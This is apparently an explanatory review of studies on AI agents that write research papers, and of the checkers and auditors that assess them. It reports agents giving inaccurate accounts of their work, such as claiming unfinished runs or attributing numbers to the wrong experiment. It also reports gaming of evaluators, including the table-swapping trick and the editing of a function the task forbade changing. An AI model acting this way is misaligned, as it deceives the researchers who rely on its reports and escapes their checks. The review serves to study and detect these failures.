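Small errors also add up because a paper passes the integrity check only if it satisfies every question, and there were about 18 per submission. An agent that had a 90% chance of satisfying each question, independently of the others, would satisfy all 18 only 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 90.4% of its integrity questions, and 27% of its papers passed. A failed integrity check can therefore mean that a paper has one wrong detail or many.

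### How the agents checked their own work

Before grading, the agents had up to five chances to correct their papers. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it in the same folder and had it assess its own submission. If it judged the submission complete, the work ended.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found lenient checking in 58, meaning that the agent took a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes the figure as 58 of 64 "self-assessments", but the 64 are whole runs, and each may include many checks.

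The six runs without lenient checking were all by GPT-5.6 Sol, which did 12 of the 64 runs. All 52 runs by the other agents in the sample had lenient checking. According to the article's text, the sample covers all nine agents, but the article's list of the 64 runs includes none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The figure of 58 of 64 therefore doesn't cover two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity check.

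The AI model Claude Opus 5 first proposed labels for the behaviours each run showed, and three of the researchers then reviewed them. They agreed immediately on 156 of 192 labels and settled the rest by discussion. Starting from a model's proposals may have made them more likely to agree, though the printed extracts support the labels they accompany.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at each of two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

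Other checks tested the wrong thing. Claude Opus 4.8 declared a paper "verified end to end" after checking for typesetting errors and leftover placeholders. More than 500 steps later, it discovered that a table listed only 17 of the method's 27 features. While the first of four required reference cases was still running, GLM-5.3 wrote in a file that it had run all four. The first case later failed.

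In one run, an agent also checked its numbers properly by recalculating 105 averages in its results summary from the raw logs, and it found no mismatch. This kind of check traces each number to the runs that produced it, which counting files or finished jobs does not do.

The researchers counted 34 runs in which an agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall or moved on instead of fixing it. In 21 runs, the agent replaced the required work with something smaller or easier. Reporting a shortfall is honest, so this behaviour explains failures of completeness and sufficiency better than failures of integrity.

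### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from a sample of 18 submissions and looked for the source of each by hand, because the judge's verdict that a number contradicts the evidence doesn't show where the number came from. For each number, the annotator saw the passage with the number highlighted and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

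Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to a matching result. Another 47 appeared in the files, but only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The annotators could not find the remaining 6 in the files.

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were in the files under another description. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81%, or about four in five. They call these numbers misattributed, and give examples of several kinds:

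| Kind of error | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | The error of a different version of the model |
| Setting reported as a result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |
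| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the extra quantum operations needed | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

In another kind of error, the paper gives the result of a single seed as the average over three.

The labels are fairly reliable, but both annotators are among the study's authors. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. That annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, and 5 changed, all to "wrong source", so the counts may somewhat understate how common misattribution is.

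### Why searching the files for a number fails

An obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the reported number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. It fails because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears in them.

Suppose a project has stored 5,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 1,000 three-decimal values fall in that range, so the chance that no stored result rounds to a given value is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Someone could invent a result of 0.853 and almost certainly find a match in the files. With four decimal places there are about 10,000 possible values, and an invented one would still match about 39% of the time.

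The researchers also tested values they knew to be wrong. They took 1,351 numbers from the papers and added 7 to the last decimal place of each, so 0.8749 became 0.8756. About 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

The four-in-five figure shows that most unsupported numbers exist somewhere in the files, but not that the agents took them from there. If an agent invents a number that happens to match an unrelated value in a log, the annotator still labels it "wrong source". The multiplier of 1.57 may be such a case, since it is hard to see why an agent would copy it from a timer. The fidelity of 0.9992 is more likely to have been copied, because it appears in the files as the fidelity of the method the paper uses for comparison.

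### Matching the context as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a number belongs to the right result by comparing the words around it in the paper with the labels in the files. The program uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The program first collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, years or labels. It also records the 160 characters surrounding each number in the text, and the row label, column heading and caption for each number in a table.

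It then lists every number in the output files of the agent's programs, along with the number's label, such as a column heading or log line. It ignores the agent's code, its notes and the paper's source, because the agent could have typed a number there without getting it from an experiment.

Next, the program looks for stored values that round to the reported number, leaving out long lists of raw data. It scores each match by how many words its label shares with the passage in the paper:

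score = shared words ÷ (√(different words in the two together) × √(words in the passage))

Suppose the paper reports 85.0% accuracy for a program that sorts customer comments, in a passage with twelve distinct words. A stored value has a five-word label, and four of those words are also in the passage. The label and passage together contain thirteen different words, so the score is 4 ÷ (√13 × √12), or about 0.32. If they shared only one word, the score would be about 0.07, below the required minimum of 0.12.

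A minimum score of 0.15 is a low bar, since two shared words are enough to reach it in this example. If the stored 85.0% belonged to an older method, its label might still share "method", "test" and "accuracy" with the passage, so the score alone would not reveal the error.

Finally, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are values close to the reported one that do not appear in the paper. For 0.8749, these run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of two in the last decimal place, leaving out 0.8749. The reported number has to score higher than every decoy. In a file full of similar results with similar labels, a decoy may score just as well, in which case the context doesn't identify a single result. The program labels a number "certified" if it passes both tests, "unattributed" if the value is in the files but fails either test, and "untraced" if it has no match outside the raw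 data.

In one paper, an agent reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The human annotators agreed with the program on both numbers.

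### What the checker certified and what it missed

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the program's thresholds before they labelled any numbers. Of the 211 results with human labels, the program certified 85, and the annotators had traced 78 of those to the right source, a precision of 92% (95% interval, 84% to 97%). In submissions the researchers had set aside, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

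After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that the checker certifies only 23% of results. With the same adjustment, annotators had traced 57% of the uncertified results in the held-out submissions, and 72% in the rest, to the runs that produced them. An editor who treated every uncertified result as false would therefore usually be wrong.

The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, it found the right result but the score was slightly too low, often because the sentence gave several numbers and most of its words described the others. For 6, decoys matched just as well. For the other 18, a different entry in the files, such as a line in a log, scored highest.

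The two tests protect against different errors. With the context score alone, the program accepts 103 numbers, of which 95 are traceable, again a precision of 92%. Adding the decoys doesn't improve precision, and the program certifies fewer numbers. But the decoys reduce the share of deliberately altered values that the program accepts from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys matter most when an agent has invented a number that looks plausible beside some label in the files.

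The decoys also help answer a question the hand labels left open, which is whether the unsupported numbers come from the results they match. If they matched the files only by chance, they should beat their decoys about as often as the altered values do (3.8% of the time). Instead, 16 of the 53 (30%) beat them. The extra certified numbers in the sample raise this figure a little, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. So at least some of the unsupported numbers seem to come from the results they match. For the rest, the match may be a coincidence.

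### A language model with the same evidence

A language model might recognise the right source more often than a word-counting program. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the three closest matches, and asked it for the same labels. They compared it with the checker on 129 results that they had not used to tune either method.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Share of traceable numbers accepted |
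|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both checker and model accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The model found nearly all the traceable numbers, while the checker found about half. But across all 211 results, the model accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, while the checker accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers of either kind. Alfaqeeh and colleagues present this as the model's main weakness. Yet the model accepted many more numbers in total, and on the 129 results, the numbers it accepted were about as likely to be right as those the checker accepted. The model also depended on the checker's search to find the three matches.

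An advantage of the checker is that anyone can see which entry and which words led to its verdict. The last row of the table is probably the most useful result. When both methods accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases, so an editor could set those numbers aside and spend time on the others. When the model called a number traceable but the checker did not certify it, the model was right 80% of the time.

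### Differences between the agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the whole benchmark. It finished on 99 submissions that had results to check, which contained 14,577 numbers in total. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is based on four papers with a total of 113 numbers.

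They argue that these differences reflect how traceable the numbers are, not how easily the checker can read each agent's files. They cite the traceable numbers with human labels, of which the checker certified 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the other agents. But they had drawn the sample so that about 40% of its numbers were certified, which would hide most differences of this kind. If the checker certifies 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers and is right about 92% of those, it must certify at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers, well above its overall rate of about a third. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to clearer labels in the files, which help any checker, human or automated, but don't make the numbers more accurate.

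Claude Opus 5.5 is the odd case because the judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge answers only two or three questions about each paper's numbers, so it mostly checks the headline results. Claude Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and be less careful with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because some of the 14 uncertified numbers they read were traceable after all.

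### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra's double role raises the question of how much the results depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions, questions and grading code. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had passed 6. The two agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other 8, Claude passed 7 and GPT-6 Astra passed 1.

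The 30 submissions allow only a rough estimate. GPT-6 Astra failed 24 of them, and the second judge passed 7 of those 24. At the same rate, the second judge would pass about 33 of the benchmark's 114 failures. Around 80 of the 135 papers would still fail, even if the second judge failed none of the papers that had passed. Most of the papers fail with either judge, but the number of failures depends heavily on which one grades them.

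| Maker of the agent | Submissions | Integrity questions failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of the open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight ones last, so OpenAI's agents didn't come first only because one judge was an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could mean it favours its maker's models, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody has settled the disputed verdicts by hand, so there is no evidence about which judge is more accurate.

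### Whether to call these errors fabrication

Some of the disagreement about fabrication comes from different definitions. FabScore counts any mismatch as fabrication, so a baseline's score printed as the new method's would qualify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the word only for a number that no run produced. A high rate under the first definition is therefore compatible with a low rate under the second.

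They conclude that the typical integrity failure in this benchmark is misattribution, in which the agent did the work but reported some of it wrongly. Their evidence only partly supports this. Besides the problem of chance matches, their sample leaves out whole numbers, such as "ten seeds" or "400 rounds of training", and statements in words, such as a claim that the agent had run a required comparison. Lee and colleagues found that 68 submissions, half of the total, claimed work that was unfinished. An agent that claims ten seeds after running nine has reported a run that doesn't exist, rather than misattributing a real result.

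Neither study shows why the agents made these claims. In the case of the 41 completed runs, the agent seems to have relied on its own faulty check. GLM-5.3, by contrast, wrote that it had run all four of its reference cases shortly after noting that three were still to come. Even so, it could have written that claim in advance and never corrected it.

A press report that an agent "made up" its results is therefore premature if the only evidence is a failed integrity check. It is safer to call a number unsupported until someone has looked for its source. A number taken from the wrong run also needs a different remedy from one that was made up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents label their results clearly and insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent copying errors, although an agent could still insert a value from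 the wrong file.

The difference may not matter much to someone who relies on the paper. If the 0.9992 belongs to the baseline, the paper gives no evidence that the proposed method reaches it, however the number got there.

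## What a successful rerun does not establish

An auditor can trace a number to the right run, and a rerun can reproduce it, even when the experiment is faulty. A rerun repeats the original procedure, including any mistakes in it.

### An inflated score that reproduces exactly

In the customer comments example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 test comments are also in the training data, with the right answers attached. The program has memorised these and gets all 500 right. It is right 70% of the time on comments it has never seen, so it gets 350 of the other 500 right. Its total is 850 out of 1,000, the 85% reported in the paper.

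If *m* is the share of the test set that the program has memorised and *a* is its accuracy on new items:

reported accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

If the new program has memorised half the test and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, or 85%. If the older method scored 81% without memorising anything, it is 11 points better than the new program's 70%, but the paper shows it 4 points behind.

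A rerun gives 85% every time. Training with new random seeds makes the result look steadier than it is, because the score on the memorised half never changes. If accuracy on new comments ranges from 68% to 72% between seeds, the reported score ranges only from 84% to 86%. A checker who rewrites the program but keeps the same training and test files will probably get about 85% too. To find the fault, the checker has to compare the two files, score the 500 unseen comments separately, or collect new ones.

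Post-hoc selection can survive a rerun in the same way. *Leakage* is the general name for test information getting into training, and *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) argues that such cases call for a stricter definition of reproducibility. If a matching rerun were enough, results from plainly buggy code would count as reproducible. The proposed standard treats any error that changes or challenges a paper's findings as a failure of reproducibility. The 85% fails that standard, even though anyone can obtain it by rerunning the code.

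### Four separate checks on 75 papers

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) looked for several kinds of fault separately. The researchers, at Google Cloud AI Research, built an AI research system of the same name and compared it with AI Scientist v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five systems used the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each made three attempts at the same five problems in computer systems, such as sending data between clouds as cheaply as possible, which produced 15 papers per system. Every problem came with an evaluator, a fixed program that scores solutions.

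To check the scores, the researchers reran the submitted program for each paper's main result on the evaluator. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more if the evaluator's own scores varied a lot. They left out one problem because its score depends partly on the machine's speed, so this check covers 12 papers per system.

The researchers also looked up every reference in scholarly databases. For the other two checks, they used a language model to judge whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether it matched the method section. The model was to flag a mismatch only if the method section described a fundamentally different algorithm. They ran these two checks several times and took the majority verdict.

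| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the task's rules | References that do not exist | Method sections that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
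| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Reproducing a paper's score does little to verify the rest of the paper. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but two thirds of its method sections did not match the code, and about a fifth of its references did not exist. These counts imply that at least six of its papers reported a reproducible score but credited it to a method the code did not implement.

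One AutoResearchClaw paper described a scheduling method called STAR, which was supposed to detect conflicts with a compact binary code and estimate costs with a quick approximation. The program did neither, and ran the full simulation every time. Yet the paper's score was within 3% of the rerun's, only just outside the tolerance for a successful rerun. Anyone who built STAR from the paper's description would have a method that nobody had tested.

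A failed rerun also needs interpretation. In four of AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the model writing the paper had results from every stage of the search and reported a score from a different stage than the one that produced the submitted code. In one case, the submitted code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, from a later ablation experiment. Rerunning the submitted code catches this kind of misattributed number.

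Two of the other failures had a more innocent cause. The rerun turned on a software switch that stopped the programs from tuning their own settings, so one score fell from 26.26 to 22.34, although the system had actually measured the higher figure. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs needed helper files that were missing when the researchers ran them separately.

The results for AI Scientist v2 need particular caution. It was designed for experiments that train machine learning models, so Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its instructions. They also changed how it picked its final program. In all 15 runs, the new rule picked a different algorithm from the one the system had written about, and the researchers did not regenerate the papers. They advise against comparing v2 with the other systems on task rules or method sections. They consider its score results valid, but the new rule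 may have affected those too.

### Programs that broke the rules

A specification violation is a result obtained by breaking the rules of the task. In all ten AI Scientist v2 papers with violations, v2 imported the evaluator, tried many settings on it and kept the best. In the three papers on scheduling database transactions, v2 also changed a function that the task did not allow it to change. Meng and colleagues attribute most of these violations to the poor fit between v2 and the benchmark. V2's instructions encouraged it to test many settings, and the starter code that Meng and colleagues supplied already called the evaluator.

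AI-Researcher's violation is harder to excuse. Its task was to rearrange a table so a language model could process it faster. When consecutive rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse its earlier work, so the evaluator rewards shared beginnings. AI-Researcher's program raised its score by moving values from one column to another within a row.

For example, suppose a table of payments has columns for the payer and the recipient. Ann pays Bob in the first row, and Bob pays Cat in the second. If the program swaps the names in the first row, both rows begin with "Bob" and the score goes up, but the table now records a payment from Bob to Ann. The evaluator counted rows and characters, which stayed the same, but did not check that each value was still in its column. A rerun with that evaluator would give the same high score.

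DeepScientist and ScientistOne each produced a program that used the same trick, and both programs passed the score check. The table counts neither as a violation, because only two of the five verdicts went against DeepScientist's program and only one of the five against ScientistOne's. AutoResearchClaw's count of zero is also doubtful, because comparing its method sections with its code revealed programs written to inflate a score in three of its papers.

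Longer searches may make violations more common. Meng and colleagues ran ScientistOne on the table problem with different limits on how often it could test programs. An automated check flagged almost none of the candidates with a limit of 100 tests, about half with 200 and about 70% with 500. Each figure comes from a single run, but a system with more chances to raise its score would plausibly find more loopholes in how the evaluator calculates it.

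### How ScientistOne keeps track of its evidence

ScientistOne records where each claim comes from before it writes the paper. It first retrieves up to 100 full papers from scholarly databases and takes its references from this search instead of the model's memory. After the experiments, it drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log, an entry in a score file or a reference.

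An ordinary program then checks that each source exists and that the main score is the right one. A language model looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system revises the outline before writing the full text. A final check compares numbers with the log, citations with the abstracts of the cited papers, and descriptions of methods with the experiment records. The system rewrites or removes claims that fail and deletes the tags from the finished paper.

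In the 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched their sources. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checker, such as treating the "80GB" in a graphics processor's name as a result. But the check accepts a difference of up to 5% of the value, so a paper that reported 85% accuracy would pass even if the log showed 81%. That four-point difference is the whole gap between the two methods in the customer comments example.

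The design also failed once on a method section. The paper described a search guided by a language model, but the submitted program followed fixed rules and never called one.

Meng and colleagues built both the audit and ScientistOne, the system that came first in it. ScientistOne is designed to address the faults the audit measures, and it discards programs flagged for rule-breaking before choosing its best one. The other systems ran on a benchmark they were not designed for, and the researchers acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from them. People confirmed every failure in the first three columns of the table, so those failures are probably real. But nobody systematically searched for faults the audit had missed, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a failure.

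### Redoing an experiment from its plan

Having someone repeat the experiment without seeing the reported result is a stricter test than a rerun. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a tool that does this for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain which internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. They applied it to 30 projects: ten in which an agent had tried to replicate known findings, ten in which an agent had worked on open questions, and ten by human researchers.

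The tool, which runs on Claude Code, first executes the project's code and compares the results with the plan and the conclusions. A fresh session then repeats the experiment from the plan and code, without access to the report. Another agent compares the new findings with the original ones and allows a difference of up to 5%. Finally, the tool tests whether the finding also holds for another model or other data. This last test is fairly easy to pass because one successful example is enough and the tool has up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset.

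More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of these failures were missing packages or errors that the research agent had fixed a few steps later, so the figure does not mean that 90% of the findings were wrong.

An ordinary rerun would not have revealed some of the problems. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 but didn't mention that it had used only the first 20 examples. The fresh session followed the plan, used all the examples, and got 0.72. Rerunning the original code would have produced 0.66 again.

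In other projects the numbers were right, and a rerun could reproduce them, but they did not support the conclusion. One agent claimed to have found a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a task. A good circuit should keep most of the model's performance when the other components are switched off. This one kept −4.2%, yet the agent's report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit. In another project, switching off the supposedly important components had only 0.73 times as much effect as switching off random ones.

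Three of the researchers assessed the same projects with the same checklists, one person to each project. They found 87 problems. The tool found 67 of these and 51 others. In one of the 20 problems it missed, the report presented a figure of +0.13 for the importance of one neuron as an average over several language tasks, but the figure came from translation alone.

Bai and colleagues also tested a version of the tool that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. These versions agreed with the human assessors about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full tool, and tended to find too many faults. Some of this gap is due to questions that can't be answered from a report alone, such as whether the code runs. The human assessors had also designed the study, and no outsider confirmed the 51 extra problems.

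### Two papers whose code was not the problem

In the six-day experiment with two unpublished research questions, the agents' engineering was good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the agents fixed faults on rented graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code for every result, with a single script to reproduce them all. The researchers read the code and the records of the agents' work and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Assistant agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft.

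If the script works as described, a rerun would confirm every number. But the original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which mean "reject" and "strong reject" on the form they used.

The first question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits independently. The agent picked five traits, including cheerful and formal, trained models on text that displayed them, and measured success mainly by how many words in a model's answers came from a list for each trait. David Africa, one of the reviewers, called this measure "potentially circular". A model trained on cheerful text will use more words from the cheerful list even if its personality has not changed in any broader sense. Africa also saw no principled reason for choosing those five traits, and noted that the results did not hold when the agent tried ten.

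The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that uses TabPFN's internal workings to detect when the model's accuracy has dropped on new data. It tried a handful of internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". In his own experience those signals don't work either, so he accepted the individual results but objected to the general conclusion.

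Nguyen also doubted the comparisons. The agent had written its own version of D3M, a competing method, although the original code was public. A rerun would reproduce this version's score without showing whether it was as good as the real D3M. The agent's alternative alarm, which uses only the model's predictions, beat its competitors on artificial changes to the data. The agent did not compare them on real changes, where the alarm's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance). Nguyen also thought the alarm was essentially an earlier method, or part of another one.

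Reading the papers was enough to find most of these flaws, and AI reviewers found many of them. In one review they objected to the hand-picked traits, and in another they pointed out that six failed signals do not rule out a seventh. But they listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

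The human verdicts also have limits, partly because the reviewers co-wrote the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team published the reviews, so readers can judge for themselves objections such as the argument about circularity, which does not depend on who made it.

### What replication and experts have to settle

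Replication can help show whether an experiment tests its claim. In the personality study, people who had never seen the word lists could judge whether the model's answers sounded more cheerful. If they noticed no difference, there would be reason to doubt the original measure. But someone would have to suspect the measure before designing such a test.

*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) points out that a separately written program may avoid an error in the original. But if it follows the same flawed plan, it will repeat the flaw. For example, a new program that counted words from the same lists would probably find the same apparent control over personality. When a replication gives a different result, researchers need the original code to find out where the two programs differ.

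A checker can test whether a comparison is fair by running the competing method's own code and giving both methods the same number of attempts and the same tuning, but deciding which methods belong in the comparison takes knowledge of the field. When Meng and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge their 75 papers, its two most frequent complaints were that comparisons with published methods were missing and that nobody had tested the solutions in a complete working system. The reviewer accepted only 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, although every score the researchers had checked for that system reproduced.

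No rerun or replication can show whether a result matters. The agent's own tests had found no advantage in changing a model's weights over existing ways of steering it, so Africa asked what anyone could do with the new method that they could not already do. Reviews that raise such questions take time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each needed days of an expert's attention.

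Experts can also make mistakes that reading the code would correct. One human assessor in the interpretability study criticised an agent for switching to a different language model without giving a reason. The code showed that it switched only if the first model failed to load.

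## How reliable automated auditors are

AI systems write papers faster than people can check them, so models now do most of the auditing. A model can flag sound work as faulty or miss a real fault. It can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which is hard to notice without checking the evidence.

### The code audits at Agents4Science

Agents4Science published AI-written audits of the code that came with its submissions. Its *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 covers the code for BadScientist, the study in which AI reviewers accepted deliberately unsound papers. The auditor, Claude Code, rated the submission HIGH risk and listed seven red flags. It marked one as critical because the code calls for GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which the auditor classed as nonexistent.

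OpenAI had released all four models by August 2025, and Agents4Science was using GPT-5 as one of its reviewers. The audit is dated 14 October 2025, but it describes OpenAI's models "as of January 2025". The auditor probably relied on its training data instead of looking the names up. It also suggested that the experiments might have used private infrastructure, and advised reviewers to ask whether the names were typos.

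Three of the other flags were sound. The results were on an external website, the project had no code for calculating the paper's statistics from the reviews, and the data for calibrating the reviewers was missing. The remaining three were empty fields for access keys, instructions for writing deceptive papers, and invented results in those papers. The auditor's output described all three as expected in this project. Counting the red flags would therefore have misled an editor, although the missing results alone were a good reason to ask for more.

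The audits vary in format. Some begin with a risk level and a list of red flags, each with a file name, line number and estimated impact. Others begin with a "codebase audit result" and a true-or-false entry for "agent reproducibility", which records whether the authors documented their use of AI, not whether the code runs. The usual risk levels are LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and CRITICAL, but the *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 gives "MEDIUM-HIGH CONCERN". That audit is dated October 2024, a year before the conference, and the *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197, rated MEDIUM, also has the wrong year.

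The audits can be useful when they cite particular lines. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213, a program that chooses investments in office buildings, identifies a serious bug. The program is supposed to pass a description of the building through a three-layer neural network, but the evaluation script uses only the last layer. The auditor concluded that the published results came from the wrong calculation and rated the code HIGH.

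The script could not have produced any results, according to the audit's own figures. The last layer takes 64 numbers from the layer before it, but the description of the building has only 14, so the multiplication would stop with an error. The auditor found a real bug but got its effect wrong, which running the line once would have shown. The corrected finding is arguably worse for the paper, since its results must have come from some other code.

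The risk levels also seem inconsistent. In submission 325, a system for supervising AI models, the programs meant to verify claims looked for words such as "true" or "correct" and added a random number to the score. The demonstration reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 95% in the paper. The *Audit Summary* (2024) rates this MEDIUM, partly because the code was complete and the verifiers were documented as stand-ins. In submission 295, on finding new catalysts, the code used random numbers in place of a physics calculation, and the *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates it CRITICAL. The disclosure in submission 325 may justify some of the difference, but in both projects random numbers replaced the most important measurement.

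Another *Audit Summary*, however, found no sign of invented results, and the audit of submission 291 did not assess the code because the submission included only data. These eight audits are not a random sample, and nobody has compared them with expert verdicts, so they illustrate the kinds of error but don't show how common each is.

### Grading published social science

Expert verdicts exist for some published social science. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 112 social science papers whose results other researchers had tried to reproduce. An AI agent received each paper, its code and data, and a list of its main findings, then scored the paper from 1 to 4. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared this score with the one implied by the published reproduction report.

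| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main findings can't be reproduced | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
| 3 | The paper has minor reporting errors, such as wrong rounding | 8 |
| 4 | The main findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

The best existing agent gave the right score to 21.4% of the papers, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. Hu and colleagues then built their own, REPRO-Agent, which reached 36.6%, but giving every paper a 4 would have been right 42.9% of the time. REPRO-Agent also submits a dummy score when its assessment fails, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), so some of its correct scores may not come from an assessment.

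The test is strict, since a score of 3 in place of a 4 counts as fully wrong. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the two middle scores depend on what counts as minor. One paper with a score of 3 had rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9, when the correct one-decimal figure is 3.8. But the test leaves out the hardest cases, because Hu and colleagues included only papers that take less than two hours to reproduce.

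An auditor can also fail by misreading what the paper reports, before it checks anything. Snelleman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the hypotheses, experiments and results from 20 AI papers, and asked the papers' authors to correct the output. The authors were mostly happy with the descriptions of the experiments, but 69.6% of the individual results were wrong or missing. An auditor working from such a list would test some numbers that the paper never reported and miss some of its actual results.

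### Reanalysing 169 studies with new code

The REPRO-Bench agents are from 2025, and newer models can do much more of the statistical work themselves. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a paper, one of its claims and the data, and had it write its own analysis without seeing the original code. They call this a test of reproducibility, but it is replication in the sense used here because the code is new, and for some studies the data were new too.

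The 180 studies came from SCORE, a large project on the credibility of published social and behavioural research. Holtdirk and colleagues ran the model five times on each study and averaged the results. No run produced a usable figure for 11 of the studies, which left 169.

They compared the results using Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They set a strict tolerance of 0.05 and a broad one of 0.20. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, these would be 0.75 and 3 points.

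| | Model, all 169 studies | Model, 82 studies that people also reanalysed | People, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of the published effect | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Within 0.20 of the published effect | 50% | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion as the paper | 80% | 95% | 83% |

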